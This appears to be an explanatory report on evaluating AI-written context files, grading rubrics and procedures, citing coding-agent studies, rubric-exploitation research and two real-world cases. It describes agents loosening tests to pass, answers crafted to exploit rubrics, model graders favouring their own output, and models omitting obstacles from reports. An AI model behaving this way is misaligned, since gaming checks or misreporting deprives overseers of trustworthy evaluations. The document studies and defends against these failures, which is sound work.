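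Developer-written files outperformed model-written ones by 4.2 points (p = 0.038). That passes the usual threshold of 0.05, but it was one of four such comparisons. A simple correction divides the threshold by four, to 0.0125, which the result doesn't meet. The result is therefore only weak evidence that developers know useful things an agent can't learn from the code.

The evidence that these files raise costs is much stronger. Model-written files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the 138 tasks (p < 0.001 for both). Developer-written files raised it nearly as much. The agents followed the files' instructions. They ran more tests, searched and read more files, and used more of the project's own tools, but this extra work didn't make them succeed more often. The overviews also didn't help agents reach the relevant files sooner.

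A follow-up experiment suggests that this is because most of the useful information in the model-written files is already available elsewhere in a well-documented project. When the researchers deleted all other documentation from the 12 projects and ran three of the agents again, the model-written files improved success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files.

In another follow-up, the researchers removed one category of instructions at a time from the model-written files and reran GPT-5.2. Without the testing instructions, the average cost on the 138 tasks fell from $0.47 to $0.37. Success fell by 1.5 points on those tasks and rose by 3.4 points on SWE-bench Lite, but neither change was statistically significant. Removing the overview or the instructions on tools didn't significantly change success either.

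### What a null result can exclude

A null result, in which researchers detect no effect, rules out a wider range of effects when they test more tasks. For the 138 tasks, a drop of about 2 percentage points with a p-value of 0.37 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −6 to +2 points. The study therefore makes it very unlikely that model-written files raised these agents' average success by 5 points. It can't exclude a 1-point gain or a 5-point loss, which over 10,000 tasks would mean 100 more successes or 500 more failures.

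The results for any single agent are even less certain. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 11 fewer tasks with the model-written file than without one, but with four agents and several conditions to compare, chance could well produce one gap of that size.

The study also couldn't detect benefits that its tests didn't measure. A rule against logging patients' names, for example, wouldn't change the success rate if no test checked the logs. The study could easily miss the benefit of preventing rare faults too. If a fault would occur once in 500 tasks without a rule, there is a 76% chance that it wouldn't occur at all in 138 tasks. All the projects were in Python, which models handle well, so instructions might help more with an obscure language.

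Newer models have superseded all four in the study. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a similar experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, using 17 tasks from three projects and 288 scored runs. With the project's context file, Claude's success rate rose from 53.3% to 55.6% and GPT-5.5's fell from 58.8% to 56.9%. Again, both differences could be due to chance. This null result is weaker than the earlier one because, by Khatri's estimate, it would take about 120 to 200 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect.

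Khatri also examined attempts that had narrowly failed. The agents had usually made a programming or design mistake that no fact in a context file would have prevented. But the files sometimes changed how an agent worked. One file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, and Claude then ran it 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7. This pattern came from a handful of tasks.

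Results conflict on whether context files make agents more efficient. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), agents with a context file produced 20% less output on average, and their median completion time fell by 29%. Differences in the agents, the tasks and the way researchers supplied the file could all explain the conflict, so a company that wants to know what its own file costs will have to measure it. In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (Polandra, Higo and Kula, 2026), agents rebuilt five simple Python libraries from a context file alone, using all 31 combinations of five kinds of instruction. Including every kind did not reliably improve the code or reduce the cost of generating the file.

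### OpenAI's agent-written codebase

In August 2025, a team at OpenAI began building a software product with a rule that people would write none of the code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the first five months. (A harness is everything around the model that turns it into an agent, such as its tools, instructions and checks.) The team grew from three engineers to seven. Codex wrote about a million lines of code in roughly 1,500 merged pull requests, and hundreds of people inside OpenAI used the product. The team estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

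Codex wrote the first AGENTS.md, guided by a few existing templates, and then wrote the documentation and the linters. The team's "golden principles" include using shared packages instead of writing many similar helper functions, and checking data where it enters the system instead of guessing its format. Lopopolo presents these principles as human taste, which the team captured from review comments, code clean-ups and bugs that users reported. But agents wrote review comments too, and he doesn't say who first proposed each principle. At least one habit came from the model. The team required Codex to check incoming data but didn't specify a tool, and Codex tended to choose a library called Zod.

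People could review pull requests but didn't have to, and the team handed almost all review to agents. Engineers still set priorities, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria and validated the outcomes. They used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code. Now background agents regularly scan for departures from the principles and propose repairs. A person can review most of these repairs in under a minute before they merge automatically. When written guidance doesn't work, the team turns it into code. Custom linters enforce rules on naming, file size and logging, and their error messages include instructions for the agent to fix the problem.

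The team chose its conventions for the agent's benefit first. In Lopopolo's words, the repository is "optimized first for Codex's legibility", and the code doesn't always match people's stylistic preferences. He gives several reasons:

- An agent can't use knowledge that exists only in a chat thread or someone's head, so the team moves it into the repository.
- Agents copy whatever patterns they find, including bad ones, so the team wants its rules to apply everywhere at once.
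- Human attention is the scarcest resource. With agents producing so much code, correcting a mistake later costs less than making every change wait for review.

The team also learned not to put everything in one long AGENTS.md. The file left less room for the task itself, soon went out of date, and was hard to check. The team now uses a file of about 100 lines that points to other documents, with automatic checks for outdated or missing links and content.

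In *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler (2026) objects that all these measures concern the internal quality of the code, and that the team doesn't say how it verified that the software did what it should. She adds that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. The case also had no comparison group, so it can't show which principles helped. Lopopolo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how well such a codebase will remain coherent over years.

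The case is good evidence that a model's drafts can become enforced defaults, but it doesn't include using those defaults to judge a new AI system. The defaults could also affect oversight, because anyone who investigates a failure in this product will have to read code that the team arranged for AI to read. Strict structure and consistent names may well help people too, but the team didn't report testing whether reviewers find faults more easily in code that follows its rules.

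### Testing a rule by removing it

The clinic company could run an ablation on its context file, which means removing one part of the file to see what changes.

1. List the rules that the agent actually loads, and write down what each should achieve. Documentation may not match them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) mentions a review checker whose header gave the wrong number of rules.
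2. Choose past tasks to which the rule applies, leaving out those that the agent always or never completes. A trial run with each agent is necessary because agents differ. Of the 15 tasks that both of Khatri's agents tried, six had mixed results for one agent and not for the other.
3. Make a version of the file without the rule, and remove every copy of it. In *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), deleting a rule typically lowered compliance by 27 to 33 percentage points, but deleting a duplicate lowered it by only 12. If a linter enforces the rule, the test version must switch that off too.
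4. Run every task both ways with the same model and settings, and score the results with tests that the agent can't see or edit.
5. Record the success rate and the cost. Then place seeded faults, which are known errors, in the resulting code and measure how many the reviewers find.

Hidden tests matter most when the rule is "never loosen an existing test to make it pass". If the company scores the agent with tests the agent can edit, removing the rule may raise the success rate and lead the company to discard one of its most useful rules.

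The fifth step bears most directly on oversight, and neither Gloaguen and colleagues nor Khatri attempted it. The company would put the same kinds of fault into code written with and without the rule, then assign the changes to reviewers at random without telling them which code was written with the rule. Suppose reviewers catch 36 of 60 faults (60%) with the rule and 27 of 60 (45%) without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +33 percentage points, so the rule may have had no effect. If the percentages stay the same with 200 faults in each group, the interval narrows to between 5 and 25 points, and the company can be fairly confident that the rule helps.

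Rules can also depend on one another. In an experiment in *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), models wrote network software from a specification. Deleting one security rule raised the attack success rate from 2% to 6% across nine cases, including a case that a different rule was meant to prevent. After removing several rules one at a time, the company should therefore test the shortened file as a whole.

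The costs of running the agent are modest. In the ETH Zurich study, Sonnet 4.5 cost an average of $1.15 per task without a file and $1.33 with a model-written one, a difference of $1,800 over 10,000 tasks. At those rates, running 138 tasks with and without the whole file would cost about $342. Testing ten rules separately would take eleven versions of the file, the full one and ten with one rule missing. At 150 tasks per version and $1.33 per task, that would cost about $2,195 plus reviewers' time, more than the file adds over 10,000 tasks. It makes sense to test the whole file first, and then only the rules that block changes, take up a lot of the agent's time or affect what reviewers see.

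The company should decide beforehand what to do if a test finds no clear effect, since many will not. An ordinary rule about style or workflow should stay only if it raises success, lowers cost or helps reviewers find faults. A rule that helps reviewers can be worth keeping even if it slows the agent down. Rules against rare but serious harm need a different test, since ordinary tasks will seldom trigger them. For the rule about loosening tests, the company could set twenty tasks in which loosening a test is the easiest way to pass, and count how often the agent does it with and without the rule. The company should keep the rule at least until it has made this comparison.

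## Testing an AI-written rubric before using it to grade AI

The clinic company could test a context file by checking whether the agent did better with it, but it can't test a rubric that way, because the rubric defines what counts as better. If the rubric leaves something out, every score leaves it out too, and none of them looks wrong. The company needs evidence from outside the rubric, such as faults it planted itself or the verdicts of experts.

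Most research on AI-written rubrics comes from people who train or benchmark models. It covers what happens when one model drafts criteria and another uses them to score AI output, but not how organizations adopt such rubrics.

### How a rubric produces a score

Rubrics come from education. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, stress that a grader should be able to check each criterion on its own. With an AI-written rubric, scoring usually works like this:

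1. Someone gives a model (the generator) a task, perhaps with supporting documents, and asks for criteria.
2. The generator writes the criteria and gives each a weight. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, a method for drafting and refining rubrics, use weights of 5 for critical criteria, 3 for major ones and 1 for minor ones.
3. The system under review does the task.
4. A model grader reads the result and one criterion, and answers yes or no. In Rubricon the grader doesn't see the task, so each criterion must contain everything needed to judge it.
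5. Software combines the answers into a score.

With *m* criteria, the score is

score = (*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*v*ₘ) / (sum of the positive weights),

where *w* is a criterion's weight and *v* is 1 if the grader answered yes and 0 if it answered no.

Suppose the clinic company asks an agent to repair a booking fault. The rubric has four criteria: the fault no longer occurs (weight 5), a new test covers it (3), the agent reports anything it couldn't check (3), and the description is clear (1). An agent that misses only the reporting criterion scores 9/12, or 0.75. An agent that misses only the test criterion gets the same score, so the total doesn't show which criterion the agent missed.

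A criterion can also have a negative weight. If the rubric subtracts 5 points for editing an existing test and the first agent did that, its score falls to (9 − 5)/12, or 0.33. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), software for this kind of grading, sets any total below zero to zero. Its grader can also mark a criterion as one it cannot assess, which is useful when evidence is missing.

### Where the criteria come from

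The quickest way to get a rubric is to give a model the task and ask for one. But the criteria may be generic or have little to do with the task. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls this rubric drift and tries to prevent it by showing the model an example answer.

A model can also generate a rubric from human documents. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used models to turn reference answers in medicine and science into rubrics of 7 to 20 weighted items. Other rubrics draw on laws or financial guidelines, and the clinic company could supply its incident reports. But a model may treat incidental details of a document as requirements. When Tkachenko and colleagues had a model compare answers with an expert's and turn the differences into criteria, the new criteria tended to penalize valid alternatives to the expert's answer.

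With preference data, people choose the better of two answers and a model works out criteria that would explain their choices. The criteria can include standards that people apply but never write down. They will miss anything people didn't notice, so if the company's reviewers never looked at edited tests, their choices won't lead to a criterion about test edits.

The studies also varied the model, so it is hard to say which method is best. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that three generators trained specifically to write rubrics did worse than a general model that was simply prompted. But the trained generators were small, which may fully explain the result. Tkachenko and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison. They added example answers and any available reference material to the context of a generator trained on human preferences. Its rubrics then agreed better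 with experts' rubrics on three of four benchmarks and worse on the fourth.

### Missing and vague criteria

Yang and colleagues give a simple example of an omission. A model asked about the capital of France correctly answers Paris but places it in Asia. The AI-written rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks.

Omitting a criterion can also reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose a good rubric for coding agents would have five equally weighted criteria, and the draft omits only the one that requires the agent to leave existing tests unchanged. The pass rates below are invented.

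| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four listed criteria | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| The missing criterion | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Score on the four-item rubric | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Score on the five-item rubric | 0.86 | 0.916 |

A ranks first on the short rubric. On the full one, B ranks first, because A scores (4 × 0.95 + 0.50)/5 = 0.86 and B scores (4 × 0.90 + 0.98)/5 = 0.916. Running more tasks would make the company more confident in A's 0.95 on the short rubric, but it wouldn't reveal that the short rubric gives the wrong ranking.

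A leads by 0.05 on each of four criteria, or 0.20 in total, so B overtakes it if B leads by more than 0.20 on the missing criterion. In a longer rubric, adding that criterion might not change the ranking. With nineteen listed criteria and the same pass rates, A would still come first after the company added the twentieth, by about 0.93 to 0.90, even though A tampers with tests half the time. If a requirement is that important, the company should make it a condition for passing and report it separately, instead of averaging it with the rest.

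Vague criteria cause similar problems. In another example from Yang and colleagues, a rubric requires a definition of convergence without specifying what a correct definition contains, and an answer that gets the concept wrong receives full marks. If a code-review rubric requires "adequate tests", a grader could accept a test that runs the new code but never checks the result.

### Criteria that reward a wrong answer

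Sometimes the criterion itself is wrong. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 169 tasks that ask for a firm conclusion the supplied evidence can't support, so an honest answer has to explain the problem. One task asks for a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The material supplied includes no trials on preventing infection and only very weak evidence on hospital patients.

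One of Anthropic's Sonnet models wrote a rubric for this task that gave 20 of its 100 points for answering "0.0%" on prevention, on the grounds that there were no trials. But a lack of trials doesn't show that the effect is zero. The researchers then had another model write an answer to exploit the rubric. That answer gave the unsupported 0.0% and scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

The researchers tested eleven generators on 150 of the tasks. They counted a rubric as exploited if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one. This happened on 8% of tasks for the best generator and 26% for the worst. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%.

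Asking for a better rubric helped only somewhat. When the prompt also told the generator to reward faithful use of the evidence, the rate on the 45 hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only Claude Sonnet 5's drop was statistically significant, and it was not significant after correcting for three comparisons. Results also depended partly on luck. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each hard task, 27 of the 45 tasks had some rubrics that were exploited and some that were not. A company should therefore test the specific rubric it plans to use rather than rely on the generator's reputation.

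The percentages depend heavily on which model decides whether an answer is dishonest. With the same rubrics and answers, three checking models gave rates of 33%, 67% and 76%. Rubrics based on the researchers' notes about what the evidence allowed were never exploited on the hard tasks. That result is partly circular, because the same notes determined which answers counted as dishonest.

These tasks are deliberately difficult, and the attacking model could read the rubric. But the clinic company's agent can read its criteria too, because the company pasted the checklist into the context file. Suppose someone asks the agent how many patients a data leak affected, and the logs cover only half the period. A rubric that rewards a definite number would favour an agent that answers "none".

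### Graders that favour their own output

Even a perfect rubric can be misapplied, and model graders tend to be lenient with their own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested twelve models as graders on criteria that software can check exactly, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a given test. They measured how often each grader passed an answer that had failed a criterion. They divided the rate for the grader's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

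On a coding benchmark, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 graded correctly 97% of the time, but its few errors of this kind were concentrated in its own code. This may be partly because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. Among answers of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was lower but still between about 7 and 15. One large Qwen model showed no clear self-preference on this benchmark.

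HealthBench tests medical advice against criteria written by physicians, many of which require judgment. GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points out of 100 relative to a panel of other models, and the small Gemma 4B overrated itself by nearly 11. Criteria that impose a penalty were especially prone to this bias, which matters for oversight because many of its criteria are prohibitions.

Other studies have also found that AI graders generally favour their own output. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own output, though Llama 3 8B underrated its own. GPT and Claude graders also favoured other models from their own families. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical answers, every grader ranked its own answer higher than outside graders did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. For seven of the eight graders,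 the bias also persisted without any rubric, so better criteria alone are unlikely to eliminate it.

The choice of grader can change a conclusion even without self-preference. Rao and Callison-Burch compared research assistants from Google and OpenAI on 65 questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, Google's assistant led by 0.692 to 0.620, a statistically significant gap. With Google's own Gemini 3 Flash as the grader, it led by 0.810 to 0.771, a gap that could be due to chance.

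### Two methods for improving a draft

Yang and colleagues' method, RubricArmor, tests and revises a rubric in rounds. In each round, a model writes an answer meant to meet every criterion but fail the task. If the grader passes the answer, another model, which can't see the rubric, judges whether the flaw is real and serious. A repair model then revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the change. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

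In tests on pairs of answers where one was known to be better, RubricArmor's rubrics scored that answer higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics from a single prompt. Guessing would get 50%. Models trained with RubricArmor's rubrics also did better on 13 of 15 measures.

Writing actual bad answers was important. When the attacker only described possible flaws, accuracy was 71.7%, barely better than a single prompt. The main weakness is that one underlying model serves as the attacker, the judge of flaws and the repairer, so the whole process may miss a kind of fault that the model doesn't recognize.

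Rubricon starts with five draft rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a stronger model's answers from a weaker model's. It then adds criteria by taking useful ones from the other drafts, checking the rubric against each requirement in the task, looking for flaws in a deliberately weak answer, and looking for gaps in an answer meant to satisfy every criterion. Finally, it deletes criteria that seem misleading or too easy to satisfy. It can repeat the adding and deleting.

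Tkachenko and colleagues ranked eight models by scoring their answers with Rubricon's rubrics, then again with experts' rubrics. They compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Rubricon averaged 0.428 across four benchmarks, compared with 0.393 for the best rival and 0.364 for the drafts Rubricon had selected as starting points. On a fifth benchmark, which used people's choices between two answers, Rubricon matched those choices 59.8% of the time and the best rival 59.3%, a difference too small to show which is better.

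A correlation of 0.428 still leaves a lot of disagreement with experts. Tkachenko and colleagues call the rubrics far from perfect and recommend that experts always review them.

### What Rubricon's filter might delete

As one test of each criterion, Rubricon subtracts the weaker model's pass rate from the stronger model's and deletes the criterion if the result is below −0.10. The reasoning is that a criterion on which the weaker model does better probably rewards the wrong thing.

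Testing a rubric before using it can work well. In one HealthBench task, a user's friend has eaten peanuts, and his throat is swelling. One criterion penalized answers that stated with certainty that this was anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, so an answer that did so and told the user to call an ambulance lost marks. Rubricon deleted that criterion and six others, and the rubric's correlation with the physicians' ranking rose from 0.420 to 0.925.

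Suppose the criterion is that an agent reports any obstacle that kept it from finishing or checking its work. If the stronger model passes 60% of the time and the weaker one 75%, the difference is −0.15 and the rule deletes the criterion. This is an inference from the published rule, and Tkachenko and colleagues didn't test such a case. But the situation is realistic. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests these models more often failed to mention obstacles than their predecessor did.

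The researchers used two models of very different ability, GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, and the stronger one is probably better at most things. A reversed gap seems more likely when a company compares this year's agent with last year's.

The filter also uses only five answers from the stronger model and three from the weaker for each task. Suppose the stronger model's true pass rate on a criterion is 60% and the weaker model's is 75%, the answers are independent, and the grader makes no mistakes. The measured gap would then fall below −0.10 about 54% of the time. Even a criterion that both models pass 80% of the time would have a 37% chance of deletion.

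Rubricon's other check might also remove the criterion. In this check, a model looks for criteria that reward statements such as "data unavailable" over making reasonable assumptions and proceeding. A criterion that rewards reporting an obstacle can look much the same. The check exempts necessary safety criteria, but a model determines which criteria meet that description.

Rubricon aims to rank answers as experts would, and the filter is reasonable for that. But a company that wants to know whether a new agent has become worse at something needs the criteria with a reversed gap. The company can still use the calculation to flag criteria, but a person should read each one before anyone deletes it.

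### The case for AI-written rubrics

The most obvious advantage of AI-written rubrics is their lower cost. Tkachenko and colleagues note that a set of expert-written rubrics can require hundreds of physicians or bankers. Li and colleagues automatically produced rubrics for about 110,000 questions. Without an AI-written rubric, a small company may realistically have only a short list of criteria, or none at all.

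Models can also write comprehensive rubrics. Li and colleagues' rubrics for writing and medical questions average more than 30 criteria each and combine drafts from different model families to offset any one model's blind spots. Li and colleagues also rewrote the rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards* for the same medical questions. A model trained with the new rubrics scored 62.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.7 for one trained with the originals. However, more criteria don't always make a rubric better. When Tkachenko and colleagues simply merged their five drafts, they got 103 criteria on average and a correlation of 0.402, lower than Rubricon achieved with 32.

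Model graders are fairly consistent too. GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs. On 367 criteria that experts had already judged, it agreed with the experts 72.5% of the time, while people without the expertise agreed 64.0% of the time. These figures measure how well graders apply a rubric, not how well they write one. A consistent grader will also repeat any mistakes in the rubric.

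Rubrics written by experts have faults too. Tkachenko and colleagues left one benchmark's chemistry section out of their study because some of the experts' criteria were vague and their demands for numerical precision were inconsistent.

### A test before the first real use

The clinic company can keep most of these benefits if it tests the draft first. It should set aside past work for the test and decide in advance what result would be good enough.

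1. **Have people write criteria independently.** Two or three people who know the work each list what they would check, using incidents and complaints, before they see the model's draft. They then grade about twenty real outputs and revise their lists. This second step matters because people discover some of their standards only while grading. Shankar and colleagues (2024) described this in *Who Validates the Validators?* and called it criteria drift. The company compares the combined list with the draft and makes someone decide on every difference.

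2. **Plant known faults.** The company takes work that a person has checked and makes copies with one fault in each, such as a loosened test, a patient's name in a log or a false claim to have checked something. Suppose the grader misses 9 of 40 faults. If six of those had no matching criterion, the rubric needs new ones. If the other three had a criterion but the grader passed them anyway, the wording or the grader needs to change. The company should keep some faults back for a second test after the repairs. Even if the grader catches all of 30 new faults, the true miss rate could still be nearly 10%.

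3. **Include sound work and honest failures.** A rubric that rejects everything would catch every fault. Qin and colleagues added 48 answerable tasks to their benchmark for a similar reason, to detect rubrics that reward refusing to answer. The company should include correct changes, along with cases where the agent rightly reported that it couldn't finish.

4. **Try to cheat the rubric.** A model from a different family than the generator writes bad work that should pass, as in RubricArmor. A person confirms that each flaw is real before anyone changes the rubric.

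5. **Use graders from several model families.** None should come from the same family as a system under review, if the company can avoid it. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of five families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it, and such graders can still miss the same fault. The company should look at each grader's ranking as well as the vote. If the order of two systems depends on the grader, the test hasn't shown which is better. Pombal and colleagues also found that dropping criteria on which graders disagree reduces the bias, but the company should first try to reword them, since a disputed criterion may be an important one.

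6. **Compare the graders with experts, one criterion at a time.** Experts judge a sample without seeing the graders' verdicts. Overall agreement can mislead when most work is good. If experts fail 10 of 100 changes and a grader passes all 100, the two agree 90% of the time, yet the grader has caught nothing. Rao and Callison-Burch found a real case of this kind. Their grader was right 81% of the time about whether a chatbot's reply was too short, too long or about right, but it recognized only 14% of the replies that were too long.

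The company should keep the planted faults and the experts' verdicts out of the context file and anywhere else the agent can read. It will need them again when it compares this rubric with a replacement.

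## Approving an AI-drafted procedure

Even a checklist that tests well takes effect only when someone decides that the organization will follow it. At the clinic company, a manager read a page of sensible items and approved it.

Approval should establish that the text is accurate, that nothing required is missing, that it suits the place where people will use it, and that a named person is responsible for it. A careful read-through helps mostly with accuracy. The City of San Jose's *San Jose Generative AI Guidelines* tell staff to check AI output against several sources and record each use, and make them responsible for whatever they produce with AI. This is good advice, but a fact-check covers only the statements in the draft. *LLMs in Municipal Practice* (2026), a paper for Texas city attorneys, includes judgment among the duties a lawyer can't delegate. For a procedure, much of that judgment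 involves deciding whether the draft leaves out anything it should contain.

### The Purolea warning letter

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found a missing requirement of this kind at a drug maker in Livonia, Michigan. The agency sent the firm's owner a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), on April 2, 2026, after an inspection the previous October. The firm made homeopathic products, including some for shingles and genital herpes. The owner told inspectors that she had used AI agents to help the firm comply with FDA rules. She had used them to create product specifications, procedures, and the master records that set out how to make and check each batch.

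The firm had distributed its products without first gathering evidence that its manufacturing process reliably gave the intended quality, a step called process validation. When the inspectors pointed this out, the owner said she hadn't known the law required it, because the AI agent had never told her.

The FDA treated the lack of review as a violation in itself. It said that anyone who uses AI to help write such documents must make sure they are accurate and comply with the manufacturing rules. It cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), a paragraph of the federal regulations that makes a drug firm's quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications that affect the product. The paragraph doesn't mention AI, and the firm would have had to review a consultant's draft in the same way. If the firm resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorized person from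 its quality unit must review and clear whatever the AI produces or recommends.

Having a person clear the draft would not have been enough if that person knew as little as the owner did. She could have read and signed every page and still shipped products from an unvalidated process. The FDA also advised her to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation and help the firm meet the rules. That advice addresses the problem more directly, because a consultant would have known about validation whether or not the draft mentioned it.

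Most of the letter concerns problems unrelated to AI. Inspectors saw insects, filth and leaves in the facility, and a loading door that exposed the manufacturing area to the outdoors. The firm had released products without testing them for microbes and hadn't adequately tested its ingredients. Its quality unit hadn't made sure anyone reviewed batch records before release. The FDA also classed the shingles and herpes products as unapproved new drugs. A firm run like this might have skipped validation no matter who wrote its paperwork. An owner made the remark about the AI agent while explaining a violation to inspectors, and the letter doesn't show whether she had ever asked the agent what the law required.

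### Why the reviewer needs a separate list

Errors in a draft are easier to notice than omissions because they give the reader something to disagree with. If a draft requires reviewers to keep an agent's logs for 30 days and the company's contracts require a year, a reader who knows the contracts will probably notice. If the draft never mentions logs, the same reader has to think of them unprompted. The AI-written literature review that lacked eleven of its assigned papers seemed competent for the same reason. No known experiment has compared how often people catch errors and omissions in AI-drafted procedures, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

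With a list of requirements, the reader can see an omission as a line on the list that matches nothing in the draft. For a procedure that governs the review of AI work, the list can draw on several sources:

- laws, contracts and promises to customers;
- incidents and complaints, including those from before the company used AI;
- the AI system's permissions, meaning everything it can read, change, send or delete (if an agent can edit tests, someone should check what it does to them);
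- the people who will use the procedure, who often know the awkward cases.

As with a rubric, whoever writes the list should do so before opening the draft. A method for counting animals shows why. To estimate how many fish live in a pond, ecologists catch some, mark them and release them, then see how many fish in a second catch carry a mark. The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many requirements exist. If the draft contains *d* genuine requirements, the separate list contains *s*, and *b* appear in both, the estimated total is

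*N* = *d* × *s* / *b*.

Suppose the draft has 14 requirements, the reviewer's list has 12, and 8 appear in both. The estimated total is 14 × 12 / 8 = 21. Together they contain 18 different requirements, so about three are probably missing from both. Now suppose the reviewer reads the draft first and then lists 13 requirements, 12 of which are also in the draft. The estimate falls to 14 × 13 / 12, or about 15, and the draft and list together contain 15. Nothing seems to be missing, but only because the reviewer mostly repeated the draft.

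Even with a properly separate list, the estimate will usually be too low. People and models both tend to think of the obvious requirements and overlook the obscure ones, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance. The company should therefore treat "about three" as a reason to ask one more person, and should not take an estimate of zero as proof that the draft is complete.

The comparison can also show what the model contributed. In the first example, the draft has six requirements that the people hadn't thought of, and the people thought of four that the draft lacks. A company that refused AI drafts on principle would have missed those six. A second model can add more requirements if someone gives it the incident reports and the permissions instead of the draft. However, a model from the same family may leave out the same things.

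Someone then marks each requirement on the list as covered, partly covered, absent or deliberately left out. "Partly covered" needs the most care because a draft can mention a subject without requiring anything. For example, "consider whether logs are available" doesn't require the company to keep logs, so a reviewer can tick it even if the company has deleted them all.

### Kingsland's data center ordinance

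An accurate and fairly complete text can still be wrong for the place that adopts it. Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 residents, often does work that would otherwise go to an in-house lawyer or a grant writer. For Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), reporter Steven Hsieh obtained all 1,974 sessions from Spell's free ChatGPT account, covering November 2023 to September 2026.

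Spell had heard talk of a possible data center, and Kingsland had no standards for one. On December 23, 2025, he gave ChatGPT rules that officials had proposed in DeKalb County, near Atlanta, and asked for an ordinance for Kingsland. It produced a draft in under a minute. ChatGPT wrote and edited most of the final ordinance, including the standards for water and noise. Before the vote the following March, one council member praised the work and admitted to not knowing "who put it together". The council passed the ordinance 3-0, with one member absent.

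Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026), which takes its title from a prompt Spell wrote for an email about the episode, summarizes the problems Hsieh later found. The ordinance confined data centers of more than 100,000 square feet to light and heavy industrial zones, but Kingsland's code has no heavy industrial district. The ordinance also let the city manager waive a requirement for closed-loop cooling, which reuses water. The city held no public hearing, which Georgia law requires before zoning decisions, though Spell maintains that a hearing may not have been necessary.

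A separate ordinance on water backflow had a similar history. ChatGPT offered to expand a draft into a complete ordinance and to prepare a fee resolution and a staff guide. Spell answered "yes" to each offer, according to Raw Story, and two weeks later the city approved the package with almost no changes. Its water superintendent told Hsieh that an annual $25 registration fee should have been a one-time charge. He didn't recognize another fee, according to Downing (2026), in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*.

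Different checks would have caught these faults. Comparing the ordinance with the city's zoning code would have shown that one of the districts didn't exist, and a short conversation with the superintendent would have settled the fees. The waiver may have been deliberate, but the council should at least have known that it was granting one. The missing hearing was a fault in the adoption process rather than the draft, so even a perfect text would have had the same problem.

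The model text also needed checking, because it was only a proposal when Spell copied it. WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026) reports that DeKalb's commissioners unanimously rejected a set of data center regulations in June 2026, after about a year of consideration. These appear to be the regulations Spell copied.

Eleven days after Kingsland's vote, a businessman asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centers. By early May, city staff had reviewed the ordinance and concluded that it needed more work, according to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). Their questions included how it fitted the zoning rules and whether the city should have taken further steps before adopting it. These questions would have been useful before the vote, but staff raised them about eight weeks after it. Spell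 apologized for an "unintentional procedural oversight", and the city proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days. By then the process had been criticized for possibly breaking state public meeting laws, as The Current's *Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote* (2026) notes. The council later rescinded the ordinance, according to Downing.

Spell says that every ordinance gets human review, and that the city uses ChatGPT's text as written if it meets his needs without editing. The AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) cites the transcripts as evidence against him, because some sessions lasted three minutes or less and produced text that the city adopted word for word. That inference goes too far, because the length of a session shows how long drafting took, and Spell could have read the result afterwards. There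 is also nothing wrong with adopting a good draft unedited. But whatever review took place didn't catch a zoning district that the city doesn't have. Checking whether a draft meets his needs is also a weak way to find omissions, because the reviewer compares the text with what he already had in mind.

The same person requested the draft, reviewed it and submitted it to the council, and nobody told the council that an AI had written most of it. Still, the city got rules that limit noise and generator testing, require a special permit for large data centers and set buffers around homes. Without ChatGPT, Kingsland might have had no data center rules when the rezoning request arrived.

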